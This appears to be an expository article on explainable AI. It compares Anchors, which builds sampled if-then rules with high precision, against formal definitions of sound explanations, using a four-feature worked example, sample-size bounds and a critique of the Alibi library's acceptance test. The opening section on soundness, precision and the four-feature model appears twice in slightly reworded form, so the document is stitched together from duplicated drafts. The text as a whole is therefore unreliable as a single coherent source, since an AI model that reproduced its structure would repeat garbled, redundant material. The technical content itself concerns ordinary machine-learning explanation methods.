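# Soundness of if-then rules that explain machine-learning predictions: Anchors and formal methods compared

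## What it means for an if-then explanation to be sound

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one class from a fixed set. A bank's classifier, for example, might sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline". The best classifiers are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which are too complex for anyone to see why a particular applicant got a particular answer. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reason afterwards. One kind of explanation is an if-then rule, which gives a short list of conditions that the input meets and the class that those conditions supposedly determine.

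*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whom a classifier approves. A short explanation would be "IF income is at least 65,000 and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 30%, THEN approve". In the example, 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions get a different decision. A rule with no exceptions might need six conditions, including citizenship, account age and time in employment. Researchers disagree about whether the short rule explains the approval or misdescribes it.

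### Rules and scores

The inputs are lists of features, such as income, age and marital status, each with its own set of possible values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) defines the feature space as all combinations of those values. The space includes combinations that no real applicant has ever had, and it grows fast as features are added. Four yes/no features give 16 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. The instance is the input whose prediction somebody wants explained, together with that prediction.

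Marques-Silva sorts the well-known explanation methods into two groups, feature attribution and feature selection. Feature attribution gives each feature an importance score. LIME gets these scores by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the instance, and SHAP gets them by approximating Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Feature selection picks out a set of features. The best-known sampling method of this type is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018), two years after they introduced LIME.

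The difference matters because a rule makes a claim about other inputs, and a list of scores mostly doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point against their own earlier method, LIME. In one example, LIME gives the word "not" a positive influence on the predicted sentiment of a sentence. A reader who applied that to a second sentence would be wrong, and the scores don't show where it stops applying. The corresponding rule is that a sentence containing both "not" and "bad" gets the class "positive". Anyone can see which sentences the rule covers, and a covered sentence with a negative prediction is a counterexample.

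### Precision, coverage and counterexamples

A counterexample to a rule is an input that meets the rule's conditions but to which the classifier gives a different class from the one the rule predicts. One can either measure how common counterexamples are or require that a rule have none.

Anchors takes the first way. The method makes many altered versions of the instance and runs the classifier on each. The probability distribution from which it draws them is the perturbation distribution, D for short. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's words in place and swap other words for random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. Two quantities then describe a rule. Its precision is the probability that an altered version z gets the same class as the instance v, given that z meets the rule's conditions:

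> precision = Pr[ f(z) = f(v) | z meets the conditions ], with z drawn from D

where f is the classifier. Its coverage is the probability that a draw from D meets the conditions at all. An anchor is a rule that holds for the instance and whose precision is, with high confidence, at least a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The words "with high confidence" are there because the method, which builds a rule up condition by condition, only estimates precision from a sample. So an anchor comes with two separate allowances for error. Some share of the covered inputs may be exceptions, and there is also a small chance that the estimate of that share is off.

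Precision in this sense measures how well a rule matches a classifier's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. A rule can therefore have perfect precision even when the classifier is very inaccurate.

The second way leaves probability out. Write S for the set of features that the rule mentions and F for the feature space. The rule is sound if

> for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

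An if-then explanation is sound if every possible input that agrees with the instance on the chosen features gets the same class as the instance. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls a set S of features with this property a weak abductive explanation. Marques-Silva's talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also states the condition in negative form, that no possible input agrees with the instance on S but gets another class. The two forms are equivalent, but the negative one is more useful in practice because it turns checking soundness into a search for a single counterexample.

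The formula requires exact equality of values, whereas many anchors use ranges (one in the 2018 paper includes "28 < Age ≤ 37"). This is a small obstacle because, as Marques-Silva notes, the conditions can use relations other than equality. A rule with ranges is sound if every input inside the ranges gets the predicted class.

Soundness is also easy to achieve with long rules. A rule that lists every feature of the instance covers only that instance, so it cannot have a counterexample, but it is useless as an explanation. Logic-based researchers therefore also require that no feature in the set be superfluous, and Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach the threshold.

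This fallback works only if all inputs have the same fixed list of features. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that a sound explanation always exists under that condition, but may not exist for strings and graphs, where one input can contain another. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains all of it and is negative, so even the whole first review doesn't guarantee its class. Weinbauer and colleagues found such cases in nine of the ten molecular, protein, peptide and sentiment datasets they examined. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the problem for text by generating only sentences of the original length, which restricts the inputs considered. For tables of data, a sound rule always exists, and the debate is about the trade-offs it involves.

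### A model with four features

A very small classifier is enough to show how much precision and soundness can differ. Marques-Silva presents it as a decision tree in the 2026 talk. It has four features, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and two classes, 0 and 1.

- If x1 = 1, the class is the value of x3.
- If x1 = 0, the class is 1 when x2 = 1 or x4 = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The instance is (0, 0, 1, 1). Here x1 = 0 and x4 = 1, so the class is 1.

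The rule "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" holds for the instance. Eight of the sixteen inputs meet its condition, and the table gives each one's share of the probability under two distributions. In the first, all inputs are equally likely. In the second, x4 equals 1 with probability 0.9, each other feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all four features are independent.

| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Class | Share if all inputs are equally likely | Share if x4 = 1 nine times in ten |
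|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

When inputs are equally likely, the rule is right on seven of eight, so its precision is 7/8, or 0.875. The rule is wrong only when x1, x2 and x4 are all 0, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 under the tilted distribution, so its precision there is 0.975. The rule therefore meets a threshold of 0.95 only under the tilted distribution, even though the classifier and the instance are the same in both cases.

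The counterexample, (0, 0, 1, 0), hasn't changed either. It differs from the instance only in x4. The rule's precision is 1 − q/4, where q is the probability that x4 = 0, so the precision approaches 1 as q approaches 0. However small q is, (0, 0, 1, 0) remains in feature space with class 0. The precision reaches 1 only when q is exactly 0, which amounts to choosing to ignore inputs with x4 = 0.

Adding the condition x4 = 1 gives the rule "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1", which is sound because all four inputs that meet both conditions get class 1. Coverage drops from 1/2 to 1/4 when inputs are equally likely, but only from 0.5 to 0.45 under the tilted distribution, where nearly all inputs have x4 = 1.

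Adding conditions that are true of the instance can lower a rule's precision. With equally likely inputs, the rule "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" has a precision of 7/8. Adding x1 = 0 lowers it to 3/4, and then adding x2 = 0 lowers it to 1/2. Adding x4 = 1 as well raises it to 1. (Under the tilted distribution, the sequence is 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 1.) A sound rule's precision stays at 1 when conditions are added, because each condition only removes inputs from a set that contains no counterexamples. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) identify this lack of monotonicity as a central reason why probabilistic explanations are hard to compute. It can also mislead people who use the rule. For someone who shares the instance's first three values and doesn't know x4, the probability that the prediction is 1 is only 1/2, despite the rule's stated precision of 7/8.

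### A good explanation or a false one

There are three main positions on whether "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" is a good explanation with a rare exception or a false statement about the classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who created Anchors, hold that people understand a model when they can predict what it will do. On this view, a rule succeeds if the model's prediction is "(almost) always the same" wherever the rule applies. The rule on x3 does well by this standard under the tilted distribution, where a user who relies on it will be right 39 times in 40.

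The logic-based researchers hold that a rule with a counterexample, however rare, does not give the reason for the prediction. Marques-Silva, the most outspoken of them, states in a set of slides that "Rigorous explainability with LIME/SHAP/Anchors is a myth". Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one offers no insight into why the second was declined. If class 1 in the small model means approval, the rule on x3 is such an explanation, because the applicant at (0, 0, 1, 0) also has x3 = 1 but was declined.

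A third group accepts exceptions but wants a proved bound on how frequent they are, where Anchors offers an estimate. Izza and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, belong here too, so the second and third groups share members. They accept exceptions because a rule without any can be very long, and a shorter one may answer a person's question at least as well. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, construct a classifier with 1,000 binary features that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The first feature has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For the input in which every feature is 1, any sound rule needs 251 features, made up of the first and 250 of the rest. If the rule fixes only the first feature and the others are random, the class stays the same with probability at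 least 0.999999.

The three positions can be written as one formula. Bassan and colleagues require that the class stay the same with probability at least δ when the chosen features are fixed and the others vary. They recover the exact definition by setting δ = 1, provided the distribution covers every possible input. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) likewise treats anchors and exact explanations as special cases of one probabilistic notion. I think the dispute is about more than the value of δ, although the formula makes that look like the only difference.

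## What it means for an if-then explanation to be sound

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one class from a fixed set. A bank's classifier, for example, might sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline". The best classifiers are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which are too complex for anyone to see why a particular applicant got a particular answer. Explainable AI tries to supply the reason after the fact, sometimes as an if-then rule, which gives a short list of conditions that the input meets and the class that those conditions supposedly determine.

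In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of an applicant whom a classifier approves. A short explanation would be "IF income is at least 65,000 and the debt-to-income ratio is at most 30%, THEN approve", but 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions get a different decision. A rule with no exceptions might need six conditions, including citizenship, the age of the account and time in employment. Researchers disagree about whether the short rule explains the approval or misdescribes it.

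### Rules and scores

Each input is a list of values for features such as income, age and marital status, and each feature has a set of possible values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) defines the feature space as all combinations of those values. The space includes combinations that no real applicant has ever had, and it grows quickly with the number of features. Four yes/no features give 16 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. The instance is the input whose prediction somebody wants to explain, together with that prediction.

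Marques-Silva distinguishes feature attribution, which gives every feature an importance score, from feature selection, which picks out a set of features. LIME and SHAP are attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the instance, and SHAP approximates Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced Anchors, a feature selection method, two years after they introduced LIME.

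The difference matters because a rule is a claim about other inputs, while a list of scores mostly isn't. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point against their own earlier method, LIME. In one example, LIME gives the word "not" a positive influence on the predicted sentiment of a sentence. A reader who assumed that "not" had the same influence in another sentence could be wrong, and the scores don't show where the assumption stops holding. The corresponding rule is that a sentence containing both "not" and "bad" gets the class "positive". Readers can see which sentences this rule covers, and any covered sentence with a negative prediction is a counterexample.

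### Precision, coverage and counterexamples

A counterexample to a rule is an input that meets the rule's conditions but to which the classifier gives a different class. One can measure how common counterexamples are or require that there be none.

Anchors measures them. The method makes many altered versions of the instance and runs the classifier on each. The probability distribution from which it draws them is the perturbation distribution, D for short. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's words in place and swap other words for random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. Two quantities then describe a rule. Its precision is the probability that an altered version z gets the same class as the instance v, given that z meets the rule's conditions:

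> precision = Pr[ f(z) = f(v) | z meets the conditions ], with z drawn from D

where f is the classifier. Its coverage is the probability that a draw from D meets the conditions at all. An anchor is a rule that holds for the instance and whose precision is, with high confidence, at least a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The words "with high confidence" are there because the method, which builds a rule up condition by condition, only estimates precision from a sample. So an anchor comes with two separate allowances for error. Some share of the covered inputs may be exceptions, and there is also a small chance that the estimate of that share is off.

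Precision in this sense measures how well a rule matches a classifier's predictions, not whether those predictions are correct. A rule can therefore be perfectly precise even when the classifier is badly mistaken.

Logic-based researchers forbid counterexamples, and their definition leaves probability out. Write S for the set of features that the rule mentions and F for the feature space. The rule is sound if

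> for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

In words, every possible input that agrees with the instance on the chosen features gets the instance's class. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a set S with this property a weak abductive explanation. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk from the same year (Marques-Silva, 2026), also gives the condition in negative form: no x in F agrees with v on S and gets another class. The two forms are equivalent, but the negative one is more useful in practice because it lets us check soundness by searching for a single counterexample.

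The formula requires exact equality of values, whereas many anchors use ranges, such as "28 < Age ≤ 37" in the 2018 paper. This is a small obstacle because, as Marques-Silva notes, the conditions can use relations other than equality, and a rule with ranges is sound if every input inside the ranges gets the predicted class.

Soundness is easy to achieve if rules can be long. A rule that lists every feature of the instance covers only that instance and cannot have a counterexample. Such a rule is useless as an explanation, so logic-based researchers also require that no feature in the set be superfluous, and Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach the threshold.

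Even this fallback works only when all inputs have the same fixed list of features. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that a sound explanation always exists in that case, and show that one can fail to exist for strings and graphs, where one input can contain another. For example, a review consisting only of the word "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole of the first review doesn't guarantee the class. Weinbauer and colleagues found such cases in nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and reviews that they examined. In one collection of molecules, 14% of the entries are contained in another molecule with the opposite label. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the problem for text by choosing to generate only sentences of the original length, which excludes inputs such as "not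 great". For tabular data, a sound rule always exists, and the debate is about its drawbacks.

### A model with four features

A very small classifier, which Marques-Silva uses as a decision tree in the 2026 talk, can show how much precision and soundness can differ. It has four features, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and two classes, 0 and 1.

- If x1 = 1, the class is the value of x3.
- If x1 = 0, the class is 1 when x2 = 1 or x4 = 1, and 0 otherwise.

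The instance is (0, 0, 1, 1). Here x1 = 0 and x4 = 1, so the class is 1.

The rule "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" holds for the instance. Eight of the sixteen inputs meet its condition, and the table gives each one's share of the probability under two distributions. In the even distribution, all inputs are equally likely. In the tilted distribution, x4 equals 1 with probability 0.9, each of the other features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all four features are independent.

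| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Class | Share, even distribution | Share, tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

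When all inputs are equally likely, the rule is right on seven of eight, so its precision is 0.875. Under the tilted distribution, the rule is wrong only when x1, x2 and x4 are all 0, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so its precision is 0.975. With the same classifier and instance, the rule therefore falls short of a 0.95 threshold under the even distribution but meets it under the tilted one.

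The counterexample (0, 0, 1, 0) hasn't changed either, and it differs from the instance only in x4. In general, the rule's precision is 1 − q/4, where q is the probability that x4 = 0. A small enough q brings the precision as close to 1 as one likes, but (0, 0, 1, 0) remains in feature space with class 0. The precision reaches 1 only when q is zero, which amounts to deciding that inputs with x4 = 0 don't count.

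Adding the condition x4 = 1 gives the rule "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1", which is sound because all four inputs that meet both conditions get class 1. The added condition reduces coverage from 1/2 to 1/4 when inputs are equally likely, but only from 0.5 to 0.45 under the tilted distribution, where nearly all inputs have x4 = 1.

Adding true facts about the instance to a rule can lower its precision. With equally likely inputs, the rule "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" has a precision of 7/8. Adding x1 = 0 lowers it to 3/4, then adding x2 = 0 lowers it to 1/2, and finally adding x4 = 1 raises it to 1. Under the tilted distribution, the sequence is 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 1. A sound rule stays sound when conditions are added, because each condition only removes inputs from a set that has no counterexamples. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point to this lack of monotonicity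 as a reason why probabilistic explanations are so hard to compute. It also means that the stated precision can mislead someone who shares the instance's first three values but doesn't know x4. The rule gives them a precision of 7/8, but the model predicts 1 for only half of the inputs with those three values.

### A good explanation or a false one

So is "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1" a good explanation with a rare exception, or is it a false statement about the classifier?

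Ribeiro and colleagues, who created Anchors, hold that people understand a model when they can predict its behavior, so a rule is successful if the model's prediction is "(almost) always the same" wherever the rule applies. By that standard, the rule on x3 does well under the tilted distribution, where a user who relies on it will be right 39 times in 40.

The logic-based researchers hold that a rule with a counterexample fails to give the reason for the prediction, however rare the counterexample is. Marques-Silva, the most outspoken of them, writes in his slides that "Rigorous explainability with LIME/SHAP/Anchors is a myth". Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one offers no insight into why the bank declined the second. If class 1 in the small model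 means approval, the rule on x3 is such an explanation, because the applicant at (0, 0, 1, 0) also has x3 = 1 but was refused.

Other researchers accept exceptions because this allows shorter rules, but they want a proof of how frequent the exceptions are, whereas Anchors offers an estimate. They include Izza and colleagues, among them Marques-Silva, who have also worked on rules without exceptions. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, construct a classifier that compares a weighted sum of 1,000 binary features with a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. For the input in which every feature is 1, any sound rule needs at least 251 features, the first and 250 others. But if only the first feature is fixed and the others are random, the class stays the same with probability at least 0.999999.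 It is hard to argue that the longer rule is the better answer to a person's question.

All of these positions can be written as one formula. Bassan and colleagues require that the class stay the same with probability at least δ when one fixes the chosen features and lets the others vary. Setting δ = 1 gives the exact definition, provided the distribution leaves no input out. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) likewise treats anchors and exact explanations as special cases of one probabilistic notion. The dispute is about more than the value of δ, however, because two anchors for different classes can apply to the same input, while two sound rules cannot, since the input would then need two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can conflict in this way, think it unlikely, and suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold if it happens.

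Sampled rules may be less sound in practice than the small model suggests. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that, on neural networks, at most a quarter of the explanations from Anchors and a similar sampling method were sufficient for the prediction, though both ran faster than a method that verifies its explanations.

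## The case for rules that hold with high probability: how Anchors works

Ribeiro and colleagues consider a person who has seen a model make a few predictions and has to guess the next one. They want her to be right when she feels sure, and don't try to prove anything about the model. They call the share of her confident guesses that are right "human precision". She can say "I don't know" when she is unsure, but if she is often confident and wrong, she can hardly claim to understand the model.

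An explanation is useful to a user if she can tell when it applies, as she can with a rule, and can rely on it when it does. Exceptions do her little harm if they are rare among the inputs she is likely to meet. Eliminating them reduces coverage. In the four-feature model, with all inputs equally likely, removing one counterexample cut the rule's coverage from half of the inputs to a quarter. A user who insisted on certainty would have had to say "I don't know" for the other three quarters. Many people would prefer the shorter rule, even with an occasional mistake.

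The method also requires only the ability to run the model on selected inputs, without access to its internals, so it works on a translation system as well as on a credit-scoring model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a network that translates English into Portuguese, where the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun. The anchor for the feminine form "esta" included the English word "question", whose Portuguese equivalent is feminine, so the network had evidently learned this gender agreement.

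Other anchors exposed faults in models. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested, one rule was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail. For one photograph, a system that answers questions about pictures answered "dog" to most questions beginning with "What", including one about the floor. Both models would still be faulty if these rules had a few exceptions, which is perhaps the best argument for tolerating exceptions. On data that the search had not used, anchors had average precisions between 93% and 99.7%. In a small user study, people mostly predicted models' behavior better with anchors than with LIME.

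### What the method promises

Write τ for the threshold that a rule's precision has to reach, here 0.95. Nobody can compute that precision exactly for an arbitrary model and distribution, because it would mean running the model on every possible altered version of the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker:

> P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The true precision of a rule A is a fixed number, so the probability here concerns the luck of the sample. With δ = 0.05, no more than one run in twenty should return a rule whose true precision is below 0.95. Together with the preference for wide coverage, this gives the search its goal:

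> maximise coverage(A) over all rules A that satisfy the condition above

Coverage matters because a single anchor usually describes little of the model's behavior. In the 2018 experiments on tabular data, the average anchor applied to between 1% and 29% of unseen rows, depending on the dataset and model. For boosted trees on the re-arrest data, the average was 4.8%, although ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the rows.

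Computing an exact solution is infeasible. With 20 features, about a million sets of conditions hold for the instance, and each further feature doubles that number. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time and examines only a small fraction of these sets.

### Growing a rule

The search starts from the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every input. Sometimes it ends there too. If a lender's model declines 98% of all altered applications, the empty rule already predicts "decline" with enough precision, and the explanation of a declined application is blank. Alibi's guide to the method warns that this can happen when one class is much more common than the others. (Alibi is a widely available open-source library of explanation methods.)

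Otherwise the method makes one candidate rule for each condition that it could add, keeps the most precise, and repeats until a rule passes. The four-feature model shows how this goes. The instance is (0, 0, 1, 1), and all inputs are equally likely. The one-condition rules have these precisions:

| Condition | Precision |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 3/4 |
| x2 = 0 | 1/2 |
| x3 = 1 | 7/8 |
| x4 = 1 | 3/4 |

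The method keeps x3 = 1. Since 7/8 is below the 0.95 threshold, it tries adding a second condition, finds that x4 = 1 is best, and returns the sound rule "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1". Under the tilted distribution, x3 = 1 alone passes the threshold, so the search would stop one step earlier and return a rule that has a counterexample.

In practice the method has to estimate these precisions by running the model on samples. Giving each candidate rule the same number of samples would waste most of them on rules that are obviously poor, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, or "arm". To pull an arm, the method draws one altered input that meets the rule and runs the model on it. The reward is 1 if the predicted class matches that of the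 instance and 0 if it doesn't. A rule's average reward in the long run is its precision.

The algorithm that decides which arm to pull is KL-LUCB, which comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of every candidate. If a share p of n samples has matched so far, the bounds enclose all values q for which

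> n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a true precision of q would fit the observed share p. A larger β gives a higher level of confidence and wider bounds. In each round the algorithm samples only the leader, which is the rule with the best average so far, and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops once the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

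The method then separately checks the leading rule against the threshold τ. If the rule's lower bound is above τ, the rule is an anchor. If τ lies between its bounds, the method keeps sampling until τ falls outside them. If the upper bound is below τ, the rule needs another condition.

A search that keeps only one rule at each step can't undo a bad choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the B best candidates. Of all the rules that pass the precision test, it returns the one with the largest coverage. It can also drop any candidate whose coverage is no better than that of an anchor it has already found, because adding conditions can't increase coverage. The published settings are B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. An ε of 0.1 is a loose tolerance, because the search may choose a candidate with a precision of 0.80 over one with 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues left studying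 the effect of these settings to later work. Each explanation took them between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Anchors works poorly on instances near the boundary between two classes, because almost any change to them changes the prediction. In one example from the 2018 paper, the model gives a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor has nine of a possible twelve conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule reveals little except that the instance is close to the boundary. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable there, but caution that users may still apply it too widely.

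### Where the samples come from

The recipe for altering the instance differs with the type of data.

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features that the rule mentions and draw the remaining values together from one row of a validation dataset. Seldon's source code for tables in Alibi, for example, picks random rows from the training data and overwrites the rule's features with values from other rows that meet the rule. The two parts of the new row then usually come from different people, so a rule with the condition "Relationship = Husband" can produce a husband whose sex is female.

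Writing the rule's values into random rows differs from conditioning on the rule, as the formal definition does. Suppose that half the rows in a dataset have A = 1 and B = 1, the other half have A = 0 and B = 0, and the model predicts the value of B. Among real rows with A = 1, the rule "IF A = 1 THEN 1" is always right. But when A = 1 is written into random rows, B equals 1 only half the time, so the measured precision is 0.5. The recipe tests combinations that never occur in the data, which makes it a tougher test than the definition suggests. It also means that a precision of 0.95 does not imply that the rule is right for 95% of the real people it describes.

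Numeric features require an extra step because a condition such as "age = 34" would cover almost nobody. Alibi cuts each numeric feature at percentiles of the training data. With cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, a person whose age falls between the first two gets three possible conditions: older than the 25th percentile, no older than the median, and no older than the 75th percentile. Combining the first condition with either of the others gives an age range.

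The cuts don't depend on where the model's prediction changes. If it changes in the middle of an interval, even a rule with every available condition may miss the precision threshold, and a rule that matches the instance exactly is no longer available as a fallback. According to Alibi's guide, the library then returns the rule with the highest coverage despite the miss, so a user should check the reported precision before trusting the rule.

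For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones. Alibi can also replace them with a placeholder for an unknown word, which takes little computing but produces broken sentences, or use a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words, which takes much more computing. By default, each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of staying unchanged, whichever option the user picks.

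Anchors is harder to apply to images. The method first divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, and a rule is a set of patches that must stay in place. Ribeiro and colleagues cover everything else with another photograph. For a picture of a beagle, the network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the patches from the dog's image appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. This shows that the network can do without features that people would consider essential to a dog. But nobody is likely to submit such pictures, so precision measured on them is weak evidence about photographs that people do take. Ribeiro and colleagues call the images "admittedly bizarre" and list realistic perturbation distributions among the method's open problems. They add that their image anchors can't be used to compare explanations across pictures.

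### What a sample can support

Suppose someone chooses a rule and then tests it on n independent samples. If the rule's true precision is below 0.95, the chance that all n match is less than 0.95ⁿ. That bound first drops below 5% at n = 59, where it is about 0.0485. So 59 samples with no mismatches support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rule's precision is at least 95%. The Kullback–Leibler bound gives the same answer. With no mismatches and β = ln(1/0.05), the lower bound on precision is 0.05^(1/n), which first exceeds 0.95 at n = 59.

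Higher precision takes more samples, but the number remains feasible. At the same confidence, establishing 99% precision takes 299 samples without a counterexample and 99.9% takes 2,995, though no number of random samples can establish 100%.

A rule with 95% precision can have thousands more counterexamples than a rule with 100% precision, which has none. For example, if a model has 20 yes/no features and a rule fixes three of them, the other 17 can vary freely, so 2¹⁷ = 131,072 inputs meet the rule. If all are equally likely, a precision of 95% allows up to 6,553 counterexamples. If the rule has just one counterexample, 59 samples have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including it.

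None of this is a defect by the standard that Ribeiro and colleagues set. They guarantee only a rule's precision under the chosen distribution, with the stated confidence. The rule may still have counterexamples, and the guarantee no longer applies when the distribution changes, as happened with the rule on x3. They don't guarantee the widest coverage, because the beam search may discard the widest rule early on. Anchors can also contradict each other, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports such contradictions for every dataset and model in a repeat of the original experiments.

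### Whether the promise survives the search

The figure of 59 holds for a rule chosen before anyone looks at the samples, but Anchors compares many rules and selects one because it does well on its samples.

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true precision just under 0.95 and each gets its own 59 samples. Each has a 4.85% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one has a clean run is 1 − 0.9515²⁰, or about 63%. A method that returned any rule with a clean run would therefore exceed its allowed error rate of one in twenty by a wide margin. Most of these errors would be rules slightly below the required precision, because much weaker rules seldom have clean runs. If the 20 candidates had a true precision of 0.90, the chance of at least one clean run would be only 4%.

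Correcting for this also takes few extra samples. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 20 candidates requires 117 clean samples for each. For all of the million or so rules over 20 features, 329 are enough, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, prove a similar bound for samples that may contain mismatches. For a text of b words and n samples per rule, the measured precision of every possible rule is within t of its true precision, with probability at least

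> 1 − 2ᵇ⁺¹ × exp(−2nt²)

With 20 words and t = 0.05, about 3,500 samples per rule give 95% confidence for all the rules at once. The same kind of bound needs about 740 samples for a single rule chosen in advance. The guarantee can therefore still hold after a search if the software corrects for the number of rules.

The search code that Seldon publishes for Alibi only partly allows for the number of rules tested. When KL-LUCB picks the promising candidates, β grows with the number of candidates and rounds, starting at about 13.7 for 20 candidates and δ = 0.1. But this stage only ranks the rules. In the later check against the threshold, β is just 2.3 for a beam width of 1, with no allowance for the other candidates. For wider beams, the code divides δ by roughly the number of candidates of one length (181 for a beam width of 10 and 20 possible conditions), although the full search covers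 several lengths.

Two other features of the code also make it easier for a weak rule to pass. If a rule's result is unclear, the code draws another batch of samples and applies the same bound again, so the rule gets several chances. The code also counts the samples that helped the rule win the ranking, which are likely to overstate its precision.

The acceptance test in Seldon's Alibi library is looser than the published one. Ribeiro and colleagues require the lower bound to exceed τ. Alibi requires the observed share of matches to reach τ and the lower bound to exceed τ − 0.05. Its default settings for tables are τ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a beam size of 1. Under these settings, 96 matches in 100 samples are enough, while the published test would require 99. The defaults therefore support a claim closer to "at least 90% precision with 90% confidence", and somewhat weaker than that because the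 bound is checked repeatedly as samples accumulate.

A user who needs the original guarantee can restore it with little extra work by taking the rule that the search returns and testing it once on fresh samples that the search did not use. Fifty-nine samples are enough if none is a mismatch. To allow for one mismatch, the user needs 93 samples and must choose that number before testing.

### What the theory says about text

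Lopardo and colleagues also asked whether Anchors picks the right words when we already know which words matter. Their proofs cover an exhaustive version of the method, which examines every possible set of words and returns the shortest one that reaches the threshold, breaking ties by highest precision. The classifiers they analyzed represent a text as a list of word counts, each weighted by how rare the word is in the whole collection, so word order makes no difference. In altered texts, the placeholder replaces the missing words.

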